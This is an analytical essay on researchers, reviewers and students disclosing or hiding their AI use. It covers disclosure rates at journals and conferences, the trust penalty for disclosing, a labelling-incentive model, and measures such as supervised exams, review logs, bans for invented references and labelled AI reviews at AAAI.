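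He and Bu estimated AI use from the adjectives in abstracts, because LLMs use some adjectives much more often than people do. Suppose an adjective appears in 1% of human abstracts and 11% of AI abstracts. If it appears in 3% of the abstracts in a group of journals, about 20% of those abstracts contain AI text. The method combines many such adjectives to estimate the share for the whole group, but it can't identify individual papers or distinguish abstracts that AI wrote from ones it only polished. Three other ways of measuring AI text showed similar trends.

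AI text increased at about the same rate in both groups, with no significant difference. This is weak evidence that the policies failed. Nearly all of them allowed AI for writing and editing, so there was little reason to expect them to slow the growth of AI use. He and Bu didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, and nearly 800 more journals required disclosure by October 2025. The policies also weren't assigned at random, and authors may write a paper before they choose a journal.

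The number of disclosures is better evidence of whether the rules work. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, or about 0.1%, disclosed using AI for writing. The share rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% by early 2025, when about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI for every one that disclosed it. About 70% of the journals had a policy, and two-thirds of the disclosures came from those journals, so policies don't seem to have made disclosure much more likely, although 76 papers are too few to be sure.

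The count of 76 is probably too low. He and Bu looked for disclosures in the methods and acknowledgements, but some journals ask for them in a separate section, a cover letter or an online form. Many of the undisclosed uses may have been permitted polishing. A critic quoted by Bradford in *The Scientist* wants publishers to stop exempting "light editing", because it has no clear boundary. These problems make it impossible to say how many authors broke a rule, but they seem unlikely to explain a ratio of 40 to 1. Even at the AACR's cancer journals, fewer than a quarter of authors reportedly disclosed their AI use.

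*Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) found signs that authors were trying to conceal their use of LLMs, and argued that publishers should make disclosure mandatory. Some medical journals already ask every author about AI use. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, studied 82,829 manuscripts submitted to the 13 JAMA Network journals between September 2023 and May 2025. Authors declared AI use in 2.7% of them, and the share rose from 1.6% to 4.2% over the period. Half of those who declared it had used AI for language and editing.

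The publisher BMJ Group made disclosure mandatory in April 2024. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) found that 5.7% of 25,114 manuscripts disclosed AI use, while earlier studies put actual use at 28% to 76%. The real gap is probably smaller, because surveys usually cover any use of AI at work, and a researcher who uses AI may not have used it for a particular manuscript.

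Reviewers for the JAMA Network declared AI use even less often, with a rate no higher than 0.9% at any of its journals. Perlis and colleagues suggest this may be because the journals' guidance forbids such use. A reviewer who answered "yes" might therefore have been admitting a violation, so the question is a poor way to measure AI use.

### Why mathematics is different

Mathematicians declare AI use much more often. *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) covers all 152 papers posted in two fields of mathematics on a website for unpublished research between 14 and 18 September 2026. In 34.9% of them, the authors reported using AI for the mathematics, and in another 5.3%, they reported using it only for things like language or figures. In 3.9%, they said they had used no AI, and the remaining 55.9% had no statement. De Bie thinks more authors probably used AI for the mathematics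 than reported it.

Computer science conferences also have high disclosure rates. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) counted disclosure statements at ICLR and at EMNLP, a language processing conference.

| Papers | How authors disclose | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Journals in many fields, early 2025 | Usually a statement in the paper | 0.43% declared AI use |
| JAMA Network, May 2025 | Compulsory question | 4.2% declared AI use |
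| BMJ Group, from April 2024 | Compulsory question | 5.7% declared AI use |
| EMNLP | Checklist | 40% had a disclosure statement |
| ICLR 2026 | Free text | 64% had a disclosure statement |
| Mathematics, September 2026 | Usually a statement in the paper | 40% declared AI use |

The form of disclosure doesn't seem to be the main reason for these differences. The JAMA Network asked every author and got a disclosure rate of 4.2%, while many mathematicians added a statement even though more than half of their colleagues posted papers without one. ICLR's free text and EMNLP's checklist drew similar details about how authors used AI. Some of the gap between medicine and mathematics must reflect actual use, because the mathematics papers are more than a year newer and LLMs had improved greatly at mathematics by then.

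A high rate of disclosure doesn't guarantee useful information. The same disclosure statement appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions. It was detailed, but it can hardly have described what all 95 groups did. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) reports that ICLR will make the disclosure section compulsory from 2027. This should increase the number of statements, but it may also encourage more copying.

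Norms probably explain part of the difference. A proof is right or wrong no matter who found it, so a mathematician who admits using AI casts less doubt on the result than a doctor who admits using it to interpret a trial. Gizmodo reports that the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, recommends disclosure. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) calls on journals and conferences to require detailed statements, and begins with one about Kretschmer's own use of an LLM to find and check facts.

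De Bie wrote to the researchers behind all 152 papers to ask for a statement, or to thank them for one. He received 33 replies, and several researchers promised to add a statement. He also advises authors who used no AI to say so in the paper. If most did, readers would start to wonder about papers with no statement, and staying silent would become less attractive.

The norm of disclosing AI use could weaken if mathematicians began to lose credit for what they disclose. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes that evaluators give no credit for any part of a paper that standard AI tools can reproduce. If evaluators denied credit only for declared AI work, authors would have a strong reason to hide it. Guo's proposal avoids this by also denying credit for reproducible work done by a human, so authors would gain no credit by concealing AI use.

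### The cost of being honest

In most settings, people trust someone less after learning that they used AI. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments for *The transparency dilemma* (2025), with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts and hiring managers. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Trust fell by 16% for professors who disclosed using AI for grading, 18% for firms and 20% for designers, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*.

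Schilke and Reimann's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025) found that trust fell most when somebody else exposed the AI use, and concludes that being upfront may be the better policy. Whether it is better depends on the chance of exposure. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does, a person who cares only about trust does better by hiding the AI use unless the chance of exposure is above 50%. The reviewers who broke ICML's ban had perhaps a 9% to 17% chance of being caught.

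*The disclosure dilemma* (2025) found a similar trade-off among 1,500 people who read public health messages. Telling them at the start that AI had written a message made it less credible, and they remembered 17% less of it. Telling them afterwards substantially damaged their trust in the source. When nobody told them, they didn't suspect AI, so an unscrupulous writer would have had little reason to disclose it.

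Nobody seems to have published a failed replication of Schilke and Reimann's experiments. Their follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, replicates the pattern and attributes the loss of trust to a feeling that AI use is unusual and shows less commitment and authenticity. If so, the loss should shrink as AI use becomes normal, and that may already be happening in mathematics.

*Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* (Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) provides the best contrary evidence. In two experiments with 1,637 people, one player wrote a message to persuade another to send them points worth real money. Some writers had an AI tool that suggested text, and some recipients knew this. In the first experiment, recipients sent similar amounts whether or not they knew AI had helped. In the second, messages written without AI earned slightly more, but disclosure made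 no difference.

These results don't contradict Schilke and Reimann's, because the task was different. Players were strangers who dealt with each other once, and few people expect a short request for money to be original work. A student expects a professor to read their essay, so learning that AI graded it matters more.

People who disclose AI use can also risk more than a loss of trust. In a study by Matthew Vetter and colleagues, summarised by the University of Economics – Varna, students who disclosed AI use were more likely to face accusations than students who hid it. Those who disclosed may have used AI more, but other students could still conclude that honesty is risky. Authors have some reason to worry too, since a study cited in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* found that human reviewers gave lower ratings to weak papers with detectable LLM text, but not to strong ones.

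### A model of who hides and who declares

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) presents a mathematical model of these incentives on a platform, such as YouTube, that takes a share of its creators' earnings. Each creator makes one piece of content, either by hand or more cheaply with AI. The platform can require creators to label AI content, but its detector is imperfect.

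Suppose a piece made with AI earns *v* if viewers don't know about the AI. If the creator labels it, viewers discount it and it earns only *sv*, where *s* is between 0 and 1. If the creator hides the AI and the platform detects it, with probability *q*, viewers discount the piece again for the deception. It then earns *skv*, with *k* also between 0 and 1, and the creator pays a penalty *F*. A creator who uses AI will label it if

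*sv* > (1 − *q*)*v* + *q*(*skv* − *F*),

which means that the penalty must exceed

*v* × [(1 − *q*) − *s*(1 − *qk*)]/*q*.

The table gives this penalty as a multiple of *v*, with *k* = 0.8, the value Wu and colleagues use in their illustrations. They also set *q* at 0.6 and assume that it is always above one half. The last column drops that assumption and uses a lower rate, closer to ICML's.

| Value left after a label (*s*) | Penalty needed if *q* = 0.6 | Penalty needed if *q* = 0.1 |
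|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.23 | 4.4 |
| 80% | None | 1.64 |
| 95% | None | 0.26 |

If detection is good and viewers don't mind AI content much, creators will label it without any penalty. When detection is poor, the penalty needed to get them to label it depends heavily on how much viewers mind. An institution that can't detect more violations could therefore lower the penalty it needs by reducing what creators lose by labeling.

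The discount *s* varies by creator. When all three strategies occur, creators whose audiences most dislike AI make their content by hand, those with tolerant audiences use AI and label it, and those in between use AI and hide it. Labels are therefore most likely to be missing where viewers would care quite a lot about them.

Wu and colleagues find that compulsory labelling raises the platform's profit only when AI's quality and its cost savings are both moderate. If AI content is poor, the rule mostly discourages people from using AI. Labels on excellent AI content make viewers undervalue good work, and the platform then does best with no penalty. Compulsory labelling always makes content more transparent but reduces creators' total profit.

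The case for dropping penalties as AI improves doesn't apply to universities. A platform earns money from a good video whoever made it, but a university needs to find out what the student can do, and an excellent AI essay hides that better than a poor one. The model also assumes that creators who used no AI can always clear themselves without effort or expense, which the students at Australian Catholic University could not. Viewers in the model also never suspect that unlabelled content was made with AI. If they did, creators would gain less by hiding their AI use, and a smaller penalty would be enough to make them label it.

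### Grading disclosure for reviewers

If reviewers disclose only whether they used AI, one who used it to correct a comma gives the same answer as one who used it instead of reading the paper. After ICML announced its rejections in March 2026, one commentator proposed that reviewers declare one of five levels of AI use. The last column of the table gives the evidence that might show that a reviewer who declared level 1 had used AI more heavily.

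| Level | What the LLM did | Evidence against a false declaration of level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Surface help | Corrected grammar and wording | – |
| 2. Structure | Wrote routine remarks | A text detector, if the reviewer pasted them in |
| 3. Understanding | Explained an equation or summarised earlier work | Usually none |
| 4. Criticism | Suggested flaws or missing citations, which the reviewer checked | None, if the reviewer used their own words |
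| 5. Delegated judgement | Wrote the whole review to fit a recommendation and score given in the prompt | A text detector or hidden-instruction test, unless the reviewer rewrote the text |

Under the proposal, reviewers would be expected to keep an audit trail at level 4, and their reviews would get extra scrutiny at level 5. Its author admits that overloaded reviewers may understate their level, but expects penalties to keep the number who do so small.

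The evidence gives little support to that expectation. Under ICML's permissive policy, more than a third of surveyed reviewers admitted to a forbidden use, and most of those uses would fall under levels 2 to 5. Reviewers who declared them honestly would face extra work or suspicion, which they could avoid by declaring level 1. A level 1 declaration would also give them an innocent explanation for any AI wording, so they could be less likely to be punished than if they had declared nothing. A good detector can still separate most AI-written reviews from polished ones, but with some false accusations.

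Asking for more detail may make the trust problem worse. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study with 40 participants, detailed statements about AI use reduced readers' trust in news articles but one-line statements did not, even though many readers preferred having the details available. The sample is too small to settle the matter, but some participants in the DAISY study worried about readers' reactions too, and one planned to "keep it high level".

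PREreview, a website where researchers publicly review papers that haven't yet appeared in a journal, uses a simpler scheme. *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* (Sansing, 2026) explains that reviewers need not declare occasionally using AI to polish a few sentences, because readers might be biased against people who write in a second language. Reviewers must declare using AI to supply ideas or structure the whole review. The website then labels the review "AI-supported" and leaves it off the reviewer's ORCID record, an online list of a researcher's work. Failing to declare such use violates the code of conduct.

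The exemption protects the people whom a total ban would burden most. But credit is one of the few rewards volunteer reviewers get, and they now lose it if they declare AI use. Reviewers who hide their AI use keep the credit unless the staff notice signs of it, such as several long reviews with the same structure in a short time. PREreview also tells reviewers never to have an AI review an entire paper for them, so anyone who declares doing that admits to breaking its guidance.

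A conference could give reviewers less reason to hide their AI use by keeping the levels they disclose confidential and ignoring them when it decides on papers or reviewing awards. It would get better figures on how reviewers use AI. But authors still wouldn't know whether an LLM had judged their paper, and the conference would have to accept reviews that it knew came from an LLM.

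## What can institutions do instead of policing AI use?

Under the deterrence condition, people comply when (*q* − *e*)*F* + *c* exceeds *b*, where *q* is the chance that a violator is punished, *e* the chance that someone who complied is punished, *F* the penalty, *c* the guilt a violator feels, and *b* the gain from breaking the rule. A heavier penalty raises only *F*. Institutions can also change the other terms, often without finding out who used AI.

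### Watching people work

Supervision mainly makes AI hard to use. It also raises *q*, because an invigilator can see a phone, and lowers *e*, because a phone on a desk is better evidence than writing style.

Lodge, Bearman and colleagues (2025), in *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence*, advise universities on behalf of TEQSA, Australia's higher education regulator. They consider it "all but impossible" to detect AI use in assessments with certainty. Universities can therefore allow AI, set tasks where using it doesn't change what students must demonstrate, or supervise students. Lodge and colleagues warn that allowing any AI use usually means allowing it for the whole task. They are too pessimistic about detecting essays pasted from an LLM, which the best detectors usually catch, but they are right about the difficulty of detecting borrowed ideas and judgement.

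The best-known version of this approach is the University of Sydney's "two-lane" model, described in *The Sydney Assessment Framework*. Students take "secure" assessments, such as exams, oral tests and clinical work, in person and under supervision. All other assessments are "open", and staff cannot ban or restrict AI use in them. A lecturer can combine the two by letting students prepare a presentation with AI and then questioning them about it face to face.

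The model also lowers *b*. An LLM may still earn a student good marks for an essay, but the University of Sydney's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment* predicts that students who skip the learning will fail the secure assessments. This works only if students have to pass those assessments. If open tasks count for 70% of the marks and a supervised exam for 30%, a student who gets 80% on the open tasks with an LLM and zero in the exam finishes with 56%, which is a pass at most universities. Sydney advises giving open tasks more weight because they take more effort, though some of its disciplines are considering requiring students to pass the secure ones.

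Supervision is expensive. In 2024, Sydney's students sat exams and in-semester tests about 287,000 times but made more than 2.2 million submissions of all kinds. Some of the other work was already done in supervised classes, but supervising all of it could still require several times as many sittings. Invigilators also have to look out for smart glasses, rings and earpieces. Sydney therefore plans its secure assessments around a few important points in each degree.

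Lodge and colleagues compare this plan with putting a secure task in every subject, which is quicker to introduce but depends on dozens of separate tasks all being secure and may lead to too many exams. Planning across a whole degree needs fewer supervised tasks but more coordination. It suits professional degrees best, and Lodge and colleagues know of few successes in degrees where students choose their own mix of subjects. Other universities are moving the same way. UNSW's *Assessment and Progression Policy Information Sheet* requires secure assessments to cover the main outcomes of its degrees from 1 January 2027.

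Oral exams are harder to fake than essays, but they take a lot of time. *What I Learned from Giving 71 Oral Exams in 12 Days* (Linn, 2026) describes one teacher who averaged about six a day. At that rate, a course with 500 students would keep one examiner busy for 85 days. Holding the exams online would save travel but weaken supervision, since AI can transcribe and assist in online oral exams, as the University of Sydney has shown its staff.

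Oral assessments can also be unfair in a new way, because a student who knows the subject but speaks haltingly could lose marks without being accused of misconduct. Hurst (2026) argues in *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn’t competence* that marking fluency penalises students who stammer. Wright and Ji (2026) warn in *AI has universities talking about oral assessment* that universities may reward confident speakers without teaching students speaking skills.

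England's regulator, the Office for Students, now favours supervision too. It expects universities to make their assessments secure, which in many cases will mean testing without AI, according to Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026). Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026) reported a provost's objection that such exams test students' skills poorly. The objection is strongest for work that takes longer than a three-hour exam, such as a research project. Questioning students about the project afterwards would answer part of the objection. There seems to be no controlled trial comparing how much students learn under each system.

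### Keeping a record of the work

A process record can raise *q* by exposing violators, lower *e* by giving honest people a way to clear themselves, and make concealment take longer. Institutions have to request the record before the work starts, which did not happen for the NeurIPS position-paper authors.

Some reviewers want journals and conferences to ask for more evidence that authors stand behind their claims before sending a paper out for review. Hullman and Siddiq (2026), in *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability*, hope to bring this about by inviting reviewers to decline papers whose prose seems to be mostly AI-generated. They don't regard declining papers as a lasting solution, because it relies on recognising AI prose.

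ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires anyone who uses an LLM to write or edit a review to also submit their own original assessment and everything they typed into the LLM. The paper's authors don't see this material, but senior organisers may. ICLR suggests that reviewers consider skipping the LLM and submitting their original text.

The rule protects independent judgement, because a reviewer who obeys it forms an opinion before consulting an LLM. But it makes honest use of an LLM much less attractive than covert use. A reviewer who declares it has to write an assessment first, so the LLM saves only the time needed to polish it, while one who hides it can still save the whole day. In the disclosure model, the rule raises *t*, the burden of declaring, so the penalty needed to stop people hiding their AI use moves closer to the penalty needed under a ban.

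People can also fake records. ICLR counts it as misrepresentation if a reviewer has AI write the "original" assessment, or if that assessment differs substantially from the final review, and may reject all the reviewer's own papers. Comparing the two texts would catch a careless forger, but an LLM can easily write a rough assessment and a polished review that match. The comparison could also cast suspicion on an honest reviewer who changed their mind after rereading the paper. A version history is harder to fake than a few paragraphs of notes, though a program could type an LLM's essay into a document over several evenings. There is little published evidence on how often people forge such records.

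An institution can give people an AI tool that keeps a log, so that it doesn't have to rely on their own records. NeurIPS designed an experiment with such a tool for its 2026 conference, using an LLM built into OpenReview, the website where reviewers submit their reviews. The system logs everything the reviewer and the LLM write to each other. For each paper, the organisers randomly assign a volunteer reviewer to work without AI, to use the LLM freely, or to use it with structured guidance. The area chairs who assess the reviews don't know which condition applied.

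NeurIPS doesn't seem to have published any results yet. The results should show what reviewers ask an LLM to do and whether guidance helps. They will be less informative about covert use, because the log covers only the approved tool and won't capture ChatGPT use in another window by a reviewer assigned to work without AI.

Logs also raise privacy concerns, since they may contain unpublished research and a reviewer's half-formed opinions. NeurIPS requires consent from both reviewers and authors, and replaces every name with a random string. This is sensible in an experiment, but an anonymous log can't be used against a reviewer who breaks the rules. A log that identifies people might deter violations in the approved tool but lead reviewers to use another one instead. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which workers preferred a commercial AI tool to the ones their employer had approved.

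### Punishing faults that anyone can check

Courts punish lawyers for false citations without establishing how the errors arose, and research institutions have begun to do the same. For its 2026 conference, ICLR treated invented references and false claims as breaches of its code of ethics, whether or not an LLM had produced them. It used text detectors only to choose papers and reviews for closer inspection, and required area chairs to find concrete evidence before it acted against a paper. Authors who received a review full of false claims could send the evidence to the chairs confidentially. Authors have a strong reason to check their reviews, although they also have a reason to complain about any harsh one.

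Under the rule, *e* is close to zero for careful people, and *q* no longer depends on recognising AI prose. The rule is meant to deter people from leaving the output unchecked, not from using AI, so *b* is just the time that checking takes.

arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, has attached a severe penalty to this sort of fault. Its statement of May 2026, quoted by FlowingData (2026), sets a one-year ban for authors who clearly failed to check an LLM's output. After that, a peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept their papers before arXiv will. The terms had become milder, or at least clearer, by July. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that the peer-review condition would apply in some cases and typically end after three papers.

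arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist or a note from the LLM telling the author to fill in the real numbers. It typically holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be listed. In collaborations of thousands, it leaves the group to identify and punish the member at fault.

A heavy penalty can get authors to check their references even when few offenders are caught. Suppose an unchecked paper has a 5% chance of containing an invented reference, moderators notice one in ten of these, and a year's ban is as bad as losing 30 days of work. An author who skips the check then loses an average of 0.05 × 0.1 × 30 = 0.15 days per paper, or a little over an hour of work. Looking up 40 references at a minute each takes 40 minutes, so checking is the better choice.

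Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale. Sigurðsson says that suspect papers put a major strain on staff and volunteer moderators, and that checking tools quickly go out of date as AI changes and users adapt. Software can still help with the simplest faults. *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process* (Cox, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPTZero found apparently invented references in NeurIPS and ICLR papers that human reviewers had already passed.

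The punishment may also fall unevenly. Yin found that invented references were spread across many papers and were especially common among small teams of early-career researchers. A one-year ban could hurt these researchers far more than it would hurt a professor with a long list of publications.

Faults that are easy to check are also becoming rarer. Aaron Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, tested 100 references from newer research tools and found that such tools almost never invent references. The tools still cite real papers for claims those papers don't support, and finding such an error requires reading the paper. As tools improve, this rule will catch fewer people who let an LLM do their thinking.

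Many peer-review judgements have never been checkable. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) sorts ten common criteria by whether anyone can verify them when a conference makes its decision. Only complete reporting can be verified fairly reliably. Correctness can be checked in part, but originality and importance can't. So if a reviewer repeats an LLM's opinion that a paper is unimportant, no one could prove that the reviewer did anything wrong.

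Wang and colleagues propose that a second person check that any important judgement is clear and supported by evidence before it can influence the decision. This check would apply equally to human and AI opinions, but it would take more reviewing time, which conferences don't have.

### Reducing the temptation

A lighter workload reduces *b*, because a day saved is worth less to someone who isn't short of time. But conferences can't easily lighten workloads when submissions are growing so fast. Kim and colleagues report that ICML submissions rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. Unless a conference can recruit reviewers at the same pace, it has to limit how many papers it reviews or ask more of each reviewer.

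Institutions can reduce the load by limiting how much people submit. arXiv now accepts only two papers a month from each author, according to Gooding (2026). The limit requires no judgement about who used AI, but it also delays honest authors who write a lot. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received 42,000 new papers in October, which is not encouraging, but it is too soon to judge the limit. It could not have a large effect if most authors already post fewer than two papers a month.

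Conferences could offer better rewards for careful reviewing, such as free registration for reviewers whose work area chairs rate highly. A reviewer who submits a poor review would lose the reward, which works like a small penalty but requires no accusation. However, a review written by an LLM might also earn the reward. In a survey described below, authors and reviewers rated AI reviews above human ones on most measures of quality. Rewarding good reviews may therefore do little to discourage covert AI use unless the reward depends on something an LLM can't easily supply, such as a useful contribution to the discussion among reviewers.

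Clearer rules reduce accidental violations. ICML's permissive policy, for example, could have said whether reviewers were allowed to ask an LLM to check the mathematics. The University of Sydney rejects detailed rules for unsupervised work, including "traffic light" schemes that tell students which uses of AI each task permits, because it can't enforce them. Clear rules can still help people who want to follow them, as Dee and Jacob's plagiarism tutorial did.

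An institution can also make AI less convenient to use. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues tested this on crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. About 30% used an LLM to summarise a text when they had no instructions about LLM use. Asking workers not to use one and adding obstacles, such as disabling copy and paste, cut LLM use by about half. But the summaries written after the request contained fewer of the important keywords.

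Later results suggest that such measures have become weaker. Apparent AI text was only about a fifth to a quarter less common under ICML's ban than under its permissive policy, even though the ban was backed by a promise, reminders and the threat of rejection. This result isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, because reviewing a paper takes far longer than writing a summary, and LLMs are now much better and more familiar. Obstacles to copying are also easier to get around. Sydney warns that browser plug-ins can answer quiz questions on the page itself without being detected. Disabling paste still slows a cheat down, but it inconveniences honest people who draft their work in another program.

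### Allowing AI and testing the result

If an institution openly allows AI use, people gain nothing by hiding it except avoiding disapproval. The institution can then judge whether the work is good enough. The largest trial of open AI use in peer review took place at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), where the organisers added one clearly labelled AI review to each of 22,977 papers.

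*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system worked. An LLM examined each paper in five stages, looking for problems with its story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code and search for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised it and revised it. All the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated computing credits. The AI gave no scores, and every paper still had at least two human reviews at that point in the review process.

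The survey afterwards collected 5,834 responses, each about one review. Respondents rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, the AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher for spotting technical errors. They were also more likely to overemphasize minor issues and to contain technical errors themselves. About 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% didn't. Among reviewers and chairs, 47% thought the AI had raised concerns that a human would have struggled to find, and 49% thought it had missed points that a human would probably have caught.

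These opinions came from volunteers who knew which reviews were AI-generated, and from a survey run by the people who built the system. But there is other evidence that AI can help. Kim and colleagues cite a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, in which an LLM gave some reviewers feedback on their drafts. Of those reviewers, 27% revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and judges who didn't know which versions had been revised found them more informative.

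Letting AI make the decision is riskier. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a test in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 conference that accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. Four models accepted nearly all of them, and the other two accepted about two-thirds. All six models are now old, and nobody told them how selective to be. Still, the result is a good reason to leave scores to people, as AAAI did. Cox and colleagues say people will also make every decision at CHI 2027, a conference on human-computer interaction.

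An official AI review doesn't stop reviewers from using AI covertly, as Verma points out. A lazy reviewer could reword the official review in ten minutes. But the area chair can compare the two, and a review that only repeats the AI's points adds nothing to the decision, whoever wrote it. Conferences can also offer AI help before reviewers have to judge a paper. ICML gave authors AI feedback on about 4,500 papers before the 2026 submission deadline and kept it separate from peer review.

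Planted errors test quality more directly than a survey does. Biswas and colleagues inserted mistakes into published papers and found that their system caught substantially more of them than a simple request to an LLM did. The human baseline is not very high. In an experiment that Kim and colleagues cite, only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted.

The same method could help with sign-off, where an error might otherwise go unnoticed until an accident. Suppose an engineering firm plants a serious error in 5% of the calculations it sends to a senior engineer for checking. An engineer who signs 20 calculations without reading them has a 64% chance of missing at least one planted error (1 − 0.95²⁰), and the firm finds out within weeks. The firm doesn't need to know whether the engineer used an LLM. It must correct each planted error before anyone builds from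 the calculation, and it shouldn't punish a single miss, because careful engineers miss things too.

Testing quality doesn't work where the purpose is to find out what a person can do alone, and it doesn't protect independent judgement.

### Matching the measures to the work

| Measure | Peer review | Grading | Hiring | Sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the work | Rarely practical | Supervised exams and oral tests at key points | In-person interviews and tasks | A second person present for critical checks |
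| Keep records | Reviewer's own assessment first, or a logged LLM | Drafts, if requested in advance | Little use for short answers | Calculations, data and inspection notes |
| Punish checkable faults | False claims about the paper, invented references | Invented sources or data | Invented experience or qualifications | Failed checks, found by audit |
| Reduce temptation | Fewer papers and more time | Clear rules and teaching | Shorter applications | Enough paid time to do the check |
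| Allow AI and test the result | Labelled AI reviews, with human decisions | Only in tasks meant for learning | Tasks that resemble the job, with AI allowed | Planted errors or independent recalculation |

A ban still makes sense where someone can watch the work. Curtin University in Australia, which switched off Turnitin's AI detection at the start of 2026, lets staff prohibit AI in supervised assessments but advises against bans elsewhere. An employer can ban AI in an in-person coding test and enforce the ban by providing the computer.

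Bans can also be useful for telling people what they owe one another. Sydney argues that any restriction it can't enforce damages an assessment. That argument is strong for graded work, where students who obey the rule lose marks relative to those who break it, but weaker for peer review, where reviewers don't compete for scores. Many ICML reviewers said that the policy was one reason they hadn't used an LLM, so the rule may have given some authors the independent reading they had asked for, even though other reviewers broke it. Reviewers asked to keep an unpublished paper confidential also need to know which tools are off limits, whether or not the conference can check.
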